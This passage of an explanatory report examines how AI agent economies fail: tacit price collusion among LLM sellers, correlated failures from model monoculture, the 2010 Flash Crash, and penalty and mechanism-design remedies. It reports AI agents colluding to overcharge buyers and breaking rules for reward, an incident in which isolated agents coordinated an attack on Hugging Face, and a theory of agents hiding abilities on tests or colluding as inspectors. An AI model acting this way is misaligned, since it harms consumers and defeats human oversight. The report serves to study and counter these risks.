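Differences in patience and information lowered prices, as the theory predicts, but not all the way to the competitive level. According to the formula, a high price lasts only if both sellers are patient, yet prices stayed 10% above the competitive level when only one was. Pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly lowered the price, though the two took more than twice as long to settle.

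Keppo and colleagues report smaller increases for the larger markets (36%, 11% and 3%) because they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers join, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Adding sellers makes collusion harder, but even with five sellers, buyers paid noticeably more than the competitive price.

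A check with GPT-5-mini, with five runs of each market, raises more concern. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. Making one of them short-sighted reduced this to 36%, and hiding one seller's past prices from the other reduced it to 42%. The monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price, so buyers in all three markets paid more than a monopolist would have charged. Telling the agents to avoid collusion lowered prices to the competitive level or well below it, but firms that profit from high prices have little reason to include that instruction.

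### Who gains when the models differ?

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared models from different companies in markets with four sellers. The models were the cheapest available versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee tested 11 combinations, running each 20 times for 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

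The measure of collusion is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits that the sellers captured. This share is 0% under normal competition and 100% under a perfect cartel.

| Four sellers | Extra monopoly profit captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
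| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers' low profits usually came from prices that drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, rather than from competition. This hurt buyers and sellers alike. Baronchelli recounts a similar case among real sellers. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' algorithms tracked each other's prices until a biology textbook was on sale for more than $23 million.

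Mixing models didn't reliably protect buyers. On average, sellers captured 31% of the extra profit in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prices were close to competitive when all four models took part, but adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market appeared to make collusion much worse. The results for specific pairs of models are tentative, since none remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

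The sellers' opening prices help to explain the pattern. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which the Gemini and Claude sellers rarely changed them. When a rival newly undercut them after that point, Gemini sellers lowered their own prices in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. The petrol stations' strategy would require a response every time. High prices in Lee's markets seem to have lasted mainly because sellers stopped trying lower ones.

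This leniency benefited sellers that charged slightly less. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and captured 59% of the extra monopoly profit available to them, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and captured 87%. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude and then Gemini, although Gemini did the most to raise the price. GPT, which did not collude, earned the least.

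Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave two GPT-4 sellers different instructions, and the seller that charged less earned more. But the seller that leads prices upwards doesn't always earn less. In Keppo and colleagues' market with a large and a small model, the large one first held the price up and later charged slightly less than its follower. An investigator therefore can't identify the seller that raised prices just by checking which one earned the most or the least. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and found that reading the agents' stated reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion either.

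### When buyers have agents too

Buyers can also use AI agents, but those agents may not protect them. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, at consumers' expense. Even without collusion, a buyer can lose out because the other side has a better agent.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the market in which Claude agents traded 69 employees' belongings, measured this disadvantage. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, two in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and two in which some used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees exchanged real goods based on the results of one all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

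On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having Haiku, the weaker model, cost people roughly an eighth of the price. The broken bike had an unusually large gap, selling for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect, so tougher instructions probably wouldn't have made up for a weaker model.

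People with the weaker agent hadn't noticed their disadvantage, and it still wasn't obvious after participants saw the results of all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. The participants were volunteers with $100 each to spend, so they may have paid less attention than someone buying a house would.

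People without an agent may be at a disadvantage too. Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products described by people or by language models. The assistants preferred the descriptions written by language models more strongly than human judges did. Someone selling a bike might need an AI to write the advert just to get other people's agents to consider it.

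### From high prices to graver harms

The pricing experiments support part of Critch's argument about the Production Web. They show that agents trying to earn money for their owners can harm other people even when nobody planned it and every agent followed its instructions. But buyers in these experiments can always refuse to buy, which limits the harm. Nearly all the experiments also fix the number of sellers, whereas high prices in a real market might attract new sellers who bring prices down. Neither limit applies to a harm like pollution, because people can't refuse to breathe the air and a new competitor wouldn't clean it.

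Prices are also unusually easy to coordinate. Sellers can see what their rivals charge, change their own prices immediately and soon find out how much they have earned. Cuts to a rival's safety testing are much harder to see, and their consequences may take years to appear. Contract terms are harder to coordinate than prices but easier than cuts to safety testing. Agents might settle on standard terms that are bad for customers, such as harsh refund policies, but these experiments don't test that.

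Tacit collusion also differs from the disasters that Critch describes. His companies compete so hard that they destroy things everyone needs, whereas colluding sellers profit at their customers' expense by holding back from competing. The ability to cooperate without an agreement could therefore be useful when competition harms the public.

The ten firms with safety checks are an example. Each earned 10 when all of them kept their checks and 4 when all had dropped them, while a firm that dropped its checks alone earned 13. Suppose they meet repeatedly, and all drop their checks for good once any firm has done so. The patience they need to keep the checks is only

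(13 − 10) ÷ (13 − 4) = ⅓.

Even fairly impatient firms could meet this condition if they could see whether the others had kept their checks. If a firm that secretly dropped its checks had only a 10% chance of being noticed each period, the threshold would rise to 3 ÷ (3 + 0.1 × 6), or about 0.83. And if the first firm to drop its checks caused a catastrophe, retaliation would come too late to help.

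## Does having many AI systems make failure less likely?

A catastrophe at one AI firm might do limited harm if everyone else's systems kept working. If a hospital's AI supplier fails, the hospital can switch to another. If one company's AI writes code with a security hole, a rival's AI may find it, and the rival has a commercial reason to tell customers. An AI system that tried to seize control would also face many others of similar ability, working for people who wanted to stop it.

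Engineers have long relied on redundancy to make failure less likely. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* gives the example of sending three engineers to check a bridge. But the second and third add little if all three learned the same wrong formula. Redundancy needs independent errors, meaning that one system's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose 100 banks each use an AI agent to process payments, and each agent fails on 1% of days. The other banks can cover for up to 19 failures, but if 20 or more agents fail on the same day, payments stop across the country.

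| Source of the failures | Average failures per day | Chance that any agent fails | Chance that 20 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | 63% | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| One tenth from a shared flaw | 1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| All from a shared flaw | 1 | 1% | 1% |

If the failures are independent, payments should stop about once in a period eight million times the age of the universe. If the agents all run on one model and its flaw causes every failure, payments stop three or four times a year. Even when only a tenth of failures come from the shared flaw, payments stop about once every three years. Counting incidents would be misleading, because with a fully shared flaw nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100.

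Economists and computer scientists call this a monoculture, the reliance of many separate users on the same or similar models, so that their errors coincide. It also weakens checking. If two AI reviewers each miss a fraction *m* of faults, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, both will miss

m² + r × m(1 − m).

If *m* is 10%, a second reviewer cuts the share of faults missed to 1% when *r* is 0, but only to 5.5% when *r* is 0.5. When *r* is 1, the second reviewer catches no additional faults.

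Adding a second model can make payment stoppages more likely. If half the banks switched to it, a flaw in either model would stop 50 banks, and payments would stop on about 2% of days instead of 1%. With six independent models, each serving at most 17 banks, two would have to fail on the same day for payments to stop, which would happen on about 0.15% of days. There have to be enough models for the system to withstand the failure of any one, but only a handful of firms sell the most capable models.

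A monoculture can arise without anyone planning it. If one model is slightly more reliable than the rest, each bank serves its own customers best by choosing it. Variety is a public good, and each bank would rather leave it to the others to use the less reliable models.

### How alike are AI models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. When different models answered the same request, their similarity scores averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advert for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto.

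These scores exaggerate the similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same question will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. They found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all the similarity. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. But when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

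Models that choose the same metaphor won't necessarily make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute describes more direct evidence from a study of over 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, though the 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question, which the banks would need to know.

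Agents can also lose their independence by communicating. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with each other, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Many agents can therefore act as one group. However, these agents all had the same owner, and rival firms' agents might have less reason to cooperate.

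### When AI advisers sell together

In finance, when many investors react the same way, they can do damage even if none of them makes a mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage people's savings, using the real returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms a view of the market, chooses shares, checks its client's risk every day and trades at once. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and three in ten halve them after a client has lost more than 15%.

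Kohli first calculated how many independent investors the agents' views amount to. Let *q* be the share of variation in views that is personal to each client, and *c* the share of the rest that all AI providers have in common. Let *H* be the sum of the providers' squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for many small providers. With enough clients, the effective number of investors is

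1 ÷ {(1 − q) × [c + (1 − c)H]}.

One provider had about 80% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes *H* 0.66. With *q* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.48, millions of clients are only as varied as two independent investors. Even with endless small providers, that number would rise only to 3.5, because their models would still have so much in common.

The market-wide selling came from the automatic risk rules, which responded to the same fall at the same time, rather than from the agents' similar views. An agent usually buys one company's shares by selling another's, so when agents agree, some shares get crowded but little money leaves the market. When agents managed 5% of the market, a severe five-day fall (one exceeded only 1% of the time) was 1.4%. This was nearly twice the fall from advisers with identical views who reviewed their clients monthly, on different days.

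Kohli then tested remedies:

| Remedy | Change in severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | 0% |
| More personal advice | +6% |
| Random noise added to agents' views | up to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A limit on agents' trading when their orders surge | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
| Slower trades, the trading limit and different settings together | −63% |

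Adding noise made the agents trade far more, and it cost clients up to 2.3% a year, while the combined remedy had no measurable cost. Varying the settings worked best when the agents' rule reacted to volatility, and slowing the trades worked best when it reacted to losses.

Having more providers helped when only one of them made an error. If the dominant provider's model misread the news for five days, share prices fell by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.19% if the provider was one of ten equals. When every provider received the same false news, prices fell by about 1.2% regardless of the number of providers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that putting more trading agents on one model makes that model a more valuable target for attackers. Using varied models is therefore also a good defence against an attack that affects one of them.

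In a simulated replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. They didn't deepen the slower fall of 2008. These figures depend on the assumptions that agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models and that no outside traders step in to profit from the falls. The mechanism is still plausible, because selling after a 15% loss protects one client at the expense of everyone else who holds the same shares.

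### The Flash Crash

Automated selling of this kind caused a crash on 6 May 2010, long before AI agents. The sequence below, in New York time, comes mostly from the official investigation, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises. It centres on the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

- **By 2:30 pm:** Worries about Greek debt had lowered the Dow Jones index by about 2.5%. Offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
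- **2:32 pm:** An investment company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- **2:41 to 2:44 pm:** High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began offloading the E-Minis they had just bought. The price fell 3%. Their trading raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster.
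- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27 pm:** These firms traded 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell another 1.7%.
- **2:45:28 pm:** Less than 1% of the morning's offers to buy remained. The exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33 pm:** Trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise.
- **By 3:08 pm:** The E-Mini was almost back to its price before the crash.

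In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Individual shares had a second crisis as E-Mini futures recovered. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices plunged, and some firms then left the market. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000.

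No single program failed on its own. The company had sold a similar number of contracts before, but that earlier sale took account of price and lasted more than five hours. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined records of individual trades and concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse by taking the last offers at each price before slower traders could. The firms whose systems paused were prudently protecting themselves from trading on bad data, but together they removed the buyers that everyone needed.

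### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker, such as the five-second pause, halts trading after a large price move so that people can check what has happened and buyers can return. The breakers covering the whole US stock market did not trigger on 6 May, so regulators quickly added breakers for individual shares. These stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. About 30 companies in the S&P 500 had fallen at least that fast on 6 May, according to *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010).

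Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an orderly reopening, and cite the five-second pause as an example. One recovery is limited evidence, since prices might have turned anyway. But the investment company's program kept selling until about 2:51 pm, while prices were rising, so its stopping can't have caused the recovery. This is consistent with the pause having given buyers time to come back. A pause by the exchange stops both buyers and sellers, whereas a firm that pauses only its own system may leave sellers with nobody to sell to.

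Kohli's simulation provides later evidence on a gentler kind of circuit breaker, which caps the AI agents' trading without stopping the market. The strictest version reduced severe falls by 59%, but it was in force on 54% of days, so it was closer to a permanent restriction than an emergency measure. When agents also traded more slowly and had varied risk settings, a looser cap was in force on only 0.7% of days. Circuit breakers may therefore work best as a backup for systems that already react differently from each other.

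It would be hard to build a circuit breaker for an economy of AI agents. An exchange can stop trading because every trade passes through it, and after the Flash Crash the exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades. When agents order chemicals, change software or run power stations, their actions don't all pass through one place, and some can't be undone.

### A market kept for people

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks AI agents could make markets more volatile if they respond alike to the same events. In *Agents of change* (2026), she said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding, and Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide breakers or kill switches for faulty AI. Reuters reported in *Bank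 of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) that the Bank had told Parliament in April it was testing for herding, and had rejected a committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

Breeden is also concerned about software that many firms share. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disrupted organisations that used it. She wants authorities to plan for many firms failing at once, and asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services. The bank taking over would need systems that the same fault couldn't disable.

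The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier doubts that circuit breakers and kill switches will be enough, calling them "partly an illusion" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026). He argues that AI agents may learn to predict people, while people can't understand or predict the agents. Investors who don't know why prices are falling may then refuse to buy, and a pause in trading won't help much if they still don't know why when it ends.

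He proposes dividing markets into segments, one of them open only to human traders. This slower market might see little business in normal times, according to Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible*, but if the AI market crashed for no clear reason, regulators would let essential trading move to the human one. Keeping it open all the time would also keep people in practice, since they couldn't relearn how to trade in the middle of a crash.

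The human market would need traders with money as well as skill. A venue with little business on ordinary days could run out of buyers within minutes, as the E-Mini did, if all the market's sellers arrived at once. Its traders would also see the AI market's prices, so they could panic too. The proposal seems most useful for a small amount of trading that can't wait, such as a company raising cash to pay its staff.

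In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the economist Raghuram Rajan questioned how alike AI agents would be. He showed that three chatbots produced quite different versions of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" when asked to rewrite it more elegantly. He argued that varied designs make it harder for AI systems to coordinate, which might also limit collusion, and asked whether AI could keep buying while people panicked. Three verses are weak evidence of how the same models would trade in a crash, and in Kohli's simulation varied views didn't prevent one. But an agent whose owner had told it to buy when others were selling could help stop a fall in prices, whichever model it ran on.

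Rajan also warned that measures to spread ownership of AI could make the systems more alike. If fifty firms download the same open-weight model, for example, the market gains fifty independent suppliers whose systems all have the same flaws.

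## Can market rules be designed so that self-interest gives good results?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. It seems well suited to a distributed takeoff, because the designer only has to change what each AI system earns from its actions, not what it wants. Some rules work well when each agent acts alone but less well when agents collude, and all of them need someone to enforce them.

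### An auction that rewards honesty

Suppose three people's AI agents want the same hour on a cluster of chips. The hour is worth £10 to Priya, £7 to Tom and £4 to Lena, but the seller doesn't know this. In a second-price auction, each agent submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, Priya's agent wins and pays £7.

Priya's bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays. If her agent bid £8, it would still pay £7, and if it bid £6, she would lose an hour that would have left her £3 better off. Tom's agent could win only by outbidding £10, and would then pay £10 for something worth £7 to him. Rules are incentive compatible if each participant does best by being honest. In this auction, bidding honestly is best whatever the others bid.

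But the rule that makes it safe for an agent to bid honestly also makes it safe for two agents to collude. If Tom's agent stays out, Priya's pays only £4, and the two owners can share the £3 she saves. Tom can't gain by breaking the deal, because his agent would still have to outbid Priya's £10. In an ordinary auction, where the winner pays their own bid, Priya's agent would have to bid just over £4 to benefit from the deal, so Tom's could cheat by bidding £5.

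### A limit on all such rules

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some goals are out of reach even without collusion. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, when neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. No set of rules can then guarantee all of the following:

- They trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
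- Both do best by being honest.
- Both take part willingly.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

Suppose the seller values the item at £5 and the buyer at £8. Both would be honest if the buyer paid the seller's £5 and the seller received the buyer's £8, since neither could then improve their price by lying. But someone else would have to supply the £3 difference. Without that money, buyers understate their values, sellers overstate theirs, and some worthwhile trades fail. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £10, the best rules allow a trade only when the buyer values the item at least £2.50 more than the seller does, and they achieve 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains from trade.

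The theorem implies that even very clever agents can't always bargain their way to the best outcome, because the loss comes from private information, not poor reasoning. They may still get close, since the loss shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join a market, and it could disappear if AI agents could prove what their owners were willing to pay.

### Charging for harm

Bargaining is harder still when the people harmed do not take part. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging whoever causes an externality for the harm it does. In the ten-firm example, a firm gains 3 by dropping its safety checks and each of the other nine loses 1, so the total harm is 9. Any charge above 3 would make the firm keep the checks.

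Pigou's charge would be the full 9, which is better than a charge of 4 when firms differ. If one firm gained 12 by dropping unusually expensive checks, it would pay the charge and drop them, and the ten firms together would be 3 better off. The regulator doesn't have to know what the checks cost each firm, but it does have to know the harm. If it guessed that the harm was 2, it would collect 20 from the ten firms without changing what they do.

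The regulator also has to be able to see what firms do. If it catches only one offender in ten, a firm expects to pay a tenth of the fine, so the fine must be more than 30 to deter it. But a firm earns only 13 if it is the only one to drop its checks. If the regulator can't fine a firm more than that, it has to catch more than 3 in 13 offenders, or about 23%.

### What happened with acid rain

The United States tried a policy similar to Pigou's charge to reduce sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. A 1990 law capped emissions from power stations and gave their owners tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Companies that could cut emissions cheaply did so and sold their spare allowances to the rest. Large plants had to measure their emissions continuously, and a company without enough allowances paid $2,000 for each excess ton, about ten times what an allowance cost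 in the late 1990s.

Power stations' emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, well below the cap of 8.95 million. Trading was only one cause of the fall. Cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming more affordable, and later regulations required further cuts.

Trading also moved pollution to places where more people lived. In 2018 the economists Ron Chan, Andrew Chupp, Maureen Cropper and Nicholas Muller estimated that the programme had saved about $200 million in 2002, compared with a uniform standard that achieved the same total emissions. But they also estimated that health damage was $2.4 billion higher than if each plant had kept to its own allowances. Plants in the more crowded east had bought allowances from plants in the west, and they needed the same allowance for each ton regardless of how many people would breathe it.

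AI regulators would have the same difficulty choosing what to count, and measuring it would be harder because no instrument detects a skipped safety check the way a smokestack monitor detects emissions.

### A rulebook for agent markets

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest building markets for AI agents in which harmful acts are easier to see and charge for. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The market could base the fee for each addition on how closely it resembles existing entries, so a 95% redundant entry would cost a lot and new, checkable information would cost little. They accept that redundancy is sometimes useful. A second report might independently confirm the first, and a fee based on similarity alone would discourage it.

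They would also require a deposit before an agent takes on high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found the agent malicious or negligent, the deposit would go to whoever the agent had harmed or to an insurance fund. This helps with firms that can't pay their fines, because the market already holds the money. But with one offender in ten caught, each of the ten firms would need a deposit of more than 30 while earning only 10. Large deposits could therefore shut out small firms. There is a little evidence that deposits work. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the threat of losing a deposit reduced collusion between AI agents with simulated bodies.

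Other rules cover agents' identities and access. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to its legal owner, so that an agent with a bad reputation couldn't return under a new name. It would register a role, such as data analyst, and get access only to the tools and data that the role requires. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents might still lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge more.

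Tomašev and colleagues concede that none of these rules solves a "leakage problem". A completely sealed market would be safe but useless, since its value comes from affecting the outside world. Any channel that lets an agent order goods or run code can also let harm out. People could approve the most important actions, but agents might submit more requests than anyone could read, or manipulate the reviewers. The researchers recommend starting with narrow, easily controlled markets, and say that many of their measures still need developing.

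### Enforced fines and a written ban

*Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, directly tested one part of this rulebook, penalties for collusion. It used the two-product market in which AI firms had earlier withdrawn from the product that a rival could make more cheaply. Two firms decide how much of each product to make, and each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50.

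Some firms had no rules. Others had a notice in their prompts that prohibited collusion and dividing the market. A third group faced enforcement by an ordinary computer program, which measured how far each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product. Firms that crossed its thresholds got a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. They could return to good standing by changing their behaviour.

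The researchers ran each version 90 times, with six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban made no reliable difference, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it.

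Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for when penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here p is the chance of a penalty, S is its expected size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the original version of this market, each firm earns about $1,444 a round in the Nash equilibrium, and $1,800 if each supplies only its cheaper product at the monopoly price. Colluding gains a firm $356, and a fine of 35% of the $1,800 would cost it $630, so the fine deters collusion if the chance of a penalty is at least 56%.

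The threat of penalties wasn't enough on its own, since firms received a warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs and the program imposed 427 fines in total. Its notices also included advice to diversify, so some of the improvement may have come from firms following that advice rather than avoiding fines.

A bigger weakness is that the program and the final scores used the same measures of specialisation and market share. The firms clearly stopped doing what the program punished, but that may not have helped buyers. In the original experiment, each firm often settled on about 80 units of the product it could make more cheaply and 5 of the other, which counts as severe collusion on the study's scale. But each product's price is $100 minus half the number of units on sale, so with 85 units of each, buyers would pay $57.50, less than the $63.33 they would pay in the Nash equilibrium. Each firm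 would also earn slightly less.

### Do penalties work elsewhere?

Garra measured prices directly, using DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the simulated pricing market. With the instructions that produced the highest prices, sellers charged 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%. Taking damages out of the sellers' profits reduced it to 8%, even though nobody told the sellers how the damages worked. The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge.

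Adding a third seller that chose random prices around the old competitive level had the largest effect. The other two sellers ended up charging less than the new market's competitive price. These results come from only seven runs of each version with one model, but they support the view that penalties are more effective than warnings. They also suggest that written rules can help in some markets, as they did when Keppo and colleagues told their agents to avoid collusion.

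Garra's regulator knew the competitive price exactly. A real regulator would have to estimate it, and high prices can have innocent causes, such as rising costs. As *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) explains, collusion depends on how sellers would react if a rival undercut them, which prices alone can't show. A regulator with access to an AI seller could test this by running a copy of the seller in a simulation and cutting a rival's price.

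Penalties may also come too late. Cahyono had each agent in a pair test a piece of code for bugs, then decide whether to accept its partner's testing of another piece. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing a complete record of it, but the limit on message length was too short for agents to send one. Accepting anyway usually earned 10 points, and the pairs learned to do so. Cahyono then took away 10 points for each acceptance that broke the rule.

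| Share of rounds in which both agents broke the rule | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

The penalty only cancelled the reward for a correct acceptance, so a larger penalty might have worked better. Telling the agents that the reward had ended didn't stop them either, and two of the three models kept breaking the rule in nearly every round. Ending the reward and erasing both agents' memories stopped the rule-breaking completely. When Cahyono erased the memories but kept the reward, it returned in 79% of rounds for DeepSeek and 12–16% for the other two models. Removing the message limit ended almost all of the rule-breaking, because agents could then read the full record and reject faulty work. The experiment also wasn't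 a market, and the rule the agents were breaking made their job impossible.

Regulators could also use penalties that have no equivalent for people. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists several, including cutting off an agent's communication, shared memory or tools. Cahyono's results suggest that erasing agents' memories would have a lasting effect only if the regulator also removed whatever rewarded the misbehaviour.

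### Rules for agents with unknown aims

Fines work on agents that want money or whose owners want it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies what a designer can do without knowing an AI agent's goals or abilities. In the paper's theory, an agent can hide an ability by doing badly on a test, but it can't fake one it lacks.

In a model of a single agent, the value of testing depends on how the agent's ability relates to its aims. If more capable agents have aims closer to the designer's, testing lets the designer do as well as if they knew everything about the agent. If more capable agents have aims further from the designer's, testing is useless, and the best policy is to give every agent the same permissions regardless of its score.

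With several agents, the designer can use one to check another. Suppose two AI inspectors examine a product, and both want it to go on sale. Half of all products are safe, and neither inspector finds anything wrong with them. The rest are faulty, and only one inspector, chosen at random, sees the fault. The designer can't examine the product, but can score each inspector's report against the other's. The scores below are nine times those of Bergemann and colleagues.

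| An inspector's score | Other reports no fault | Other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reports no fault | 7 | 1 |
| Reports a fault | 9 | −9 |

A further reward cancels out each inspector's wish to see the product sold. If the other inspector is honest, honesty earns 2 points more than lying. An inspector who found no fault thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other found none either, so honesty earns an average of 5 points and lying earns 3. An inspector who found a fault knows that the other didn't, so honesty earns 9 and lying earns 7.

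As in the auction, though, the inspectors can do better together. If both always report no fault, each scores 7, whereas honest inspectors average 6. Either could score 9 by breaking the agreement, so it wouldn't survive a single inspection. But if they work together repeatedly, the petrol stations' formula gives the patience they need as

(9 − 7) ÷ (9 − 6) = ⅔.

Incentive compatibility, as Bergemann and colleagues define it, prevents one agent from gaining by acting alone, but it doesn't prevent two agents from gaining by acting together. Inspectors who are patient enough could therefore let every faulty product through.

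Bergemann and colleagues also consider rewards that depend on the gap between two agents' actions. If one agent would otherwise aim 1 too high and the other 1 too low, these rewards can shrink both errors to 0.1 or any smaller amount. But the designer must already know how each agent's bias predicts the other's, which may not be possible in practice.

The inspection scheme requires even more of the designer, who has to know what each type of agent believes about the others and be able to give rewards of any size at no cost. The scheme might suit a company training its own models, since the rewards are only numbers, but it suits a regulator much less because other people own the agents and the rewards are real money.

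### Who would set the rules?

All these schemes assume a designer whose rules the agents can't ignore. In a distributed takeoff nobody controls the whole outcome, but somebody might still control enough of it to enforce rules. The US Congress didn't run the power companies, yet it could make them measure their emissions because they couldn't move their power stations abroad and still serve the same customers. AI agents may be harder to regulate this way because they can move to a server in another country within minutes.

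A platform could set rules for its own marketplace and exclude agents that broke them. But a platform that earns a fee on every sale would have little reason to prohibit a profitable trade that harmed outsiders. A government or an independent body might have better motives, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over any central enforcer and use its powers against everyone else.

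Setting up the rules is also a collective problem, because firms might all prefer a better-designed market but each wait for the others to join. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without deliberate action, an economy of AI agents will emerge unplanned and closely connected to the human one.

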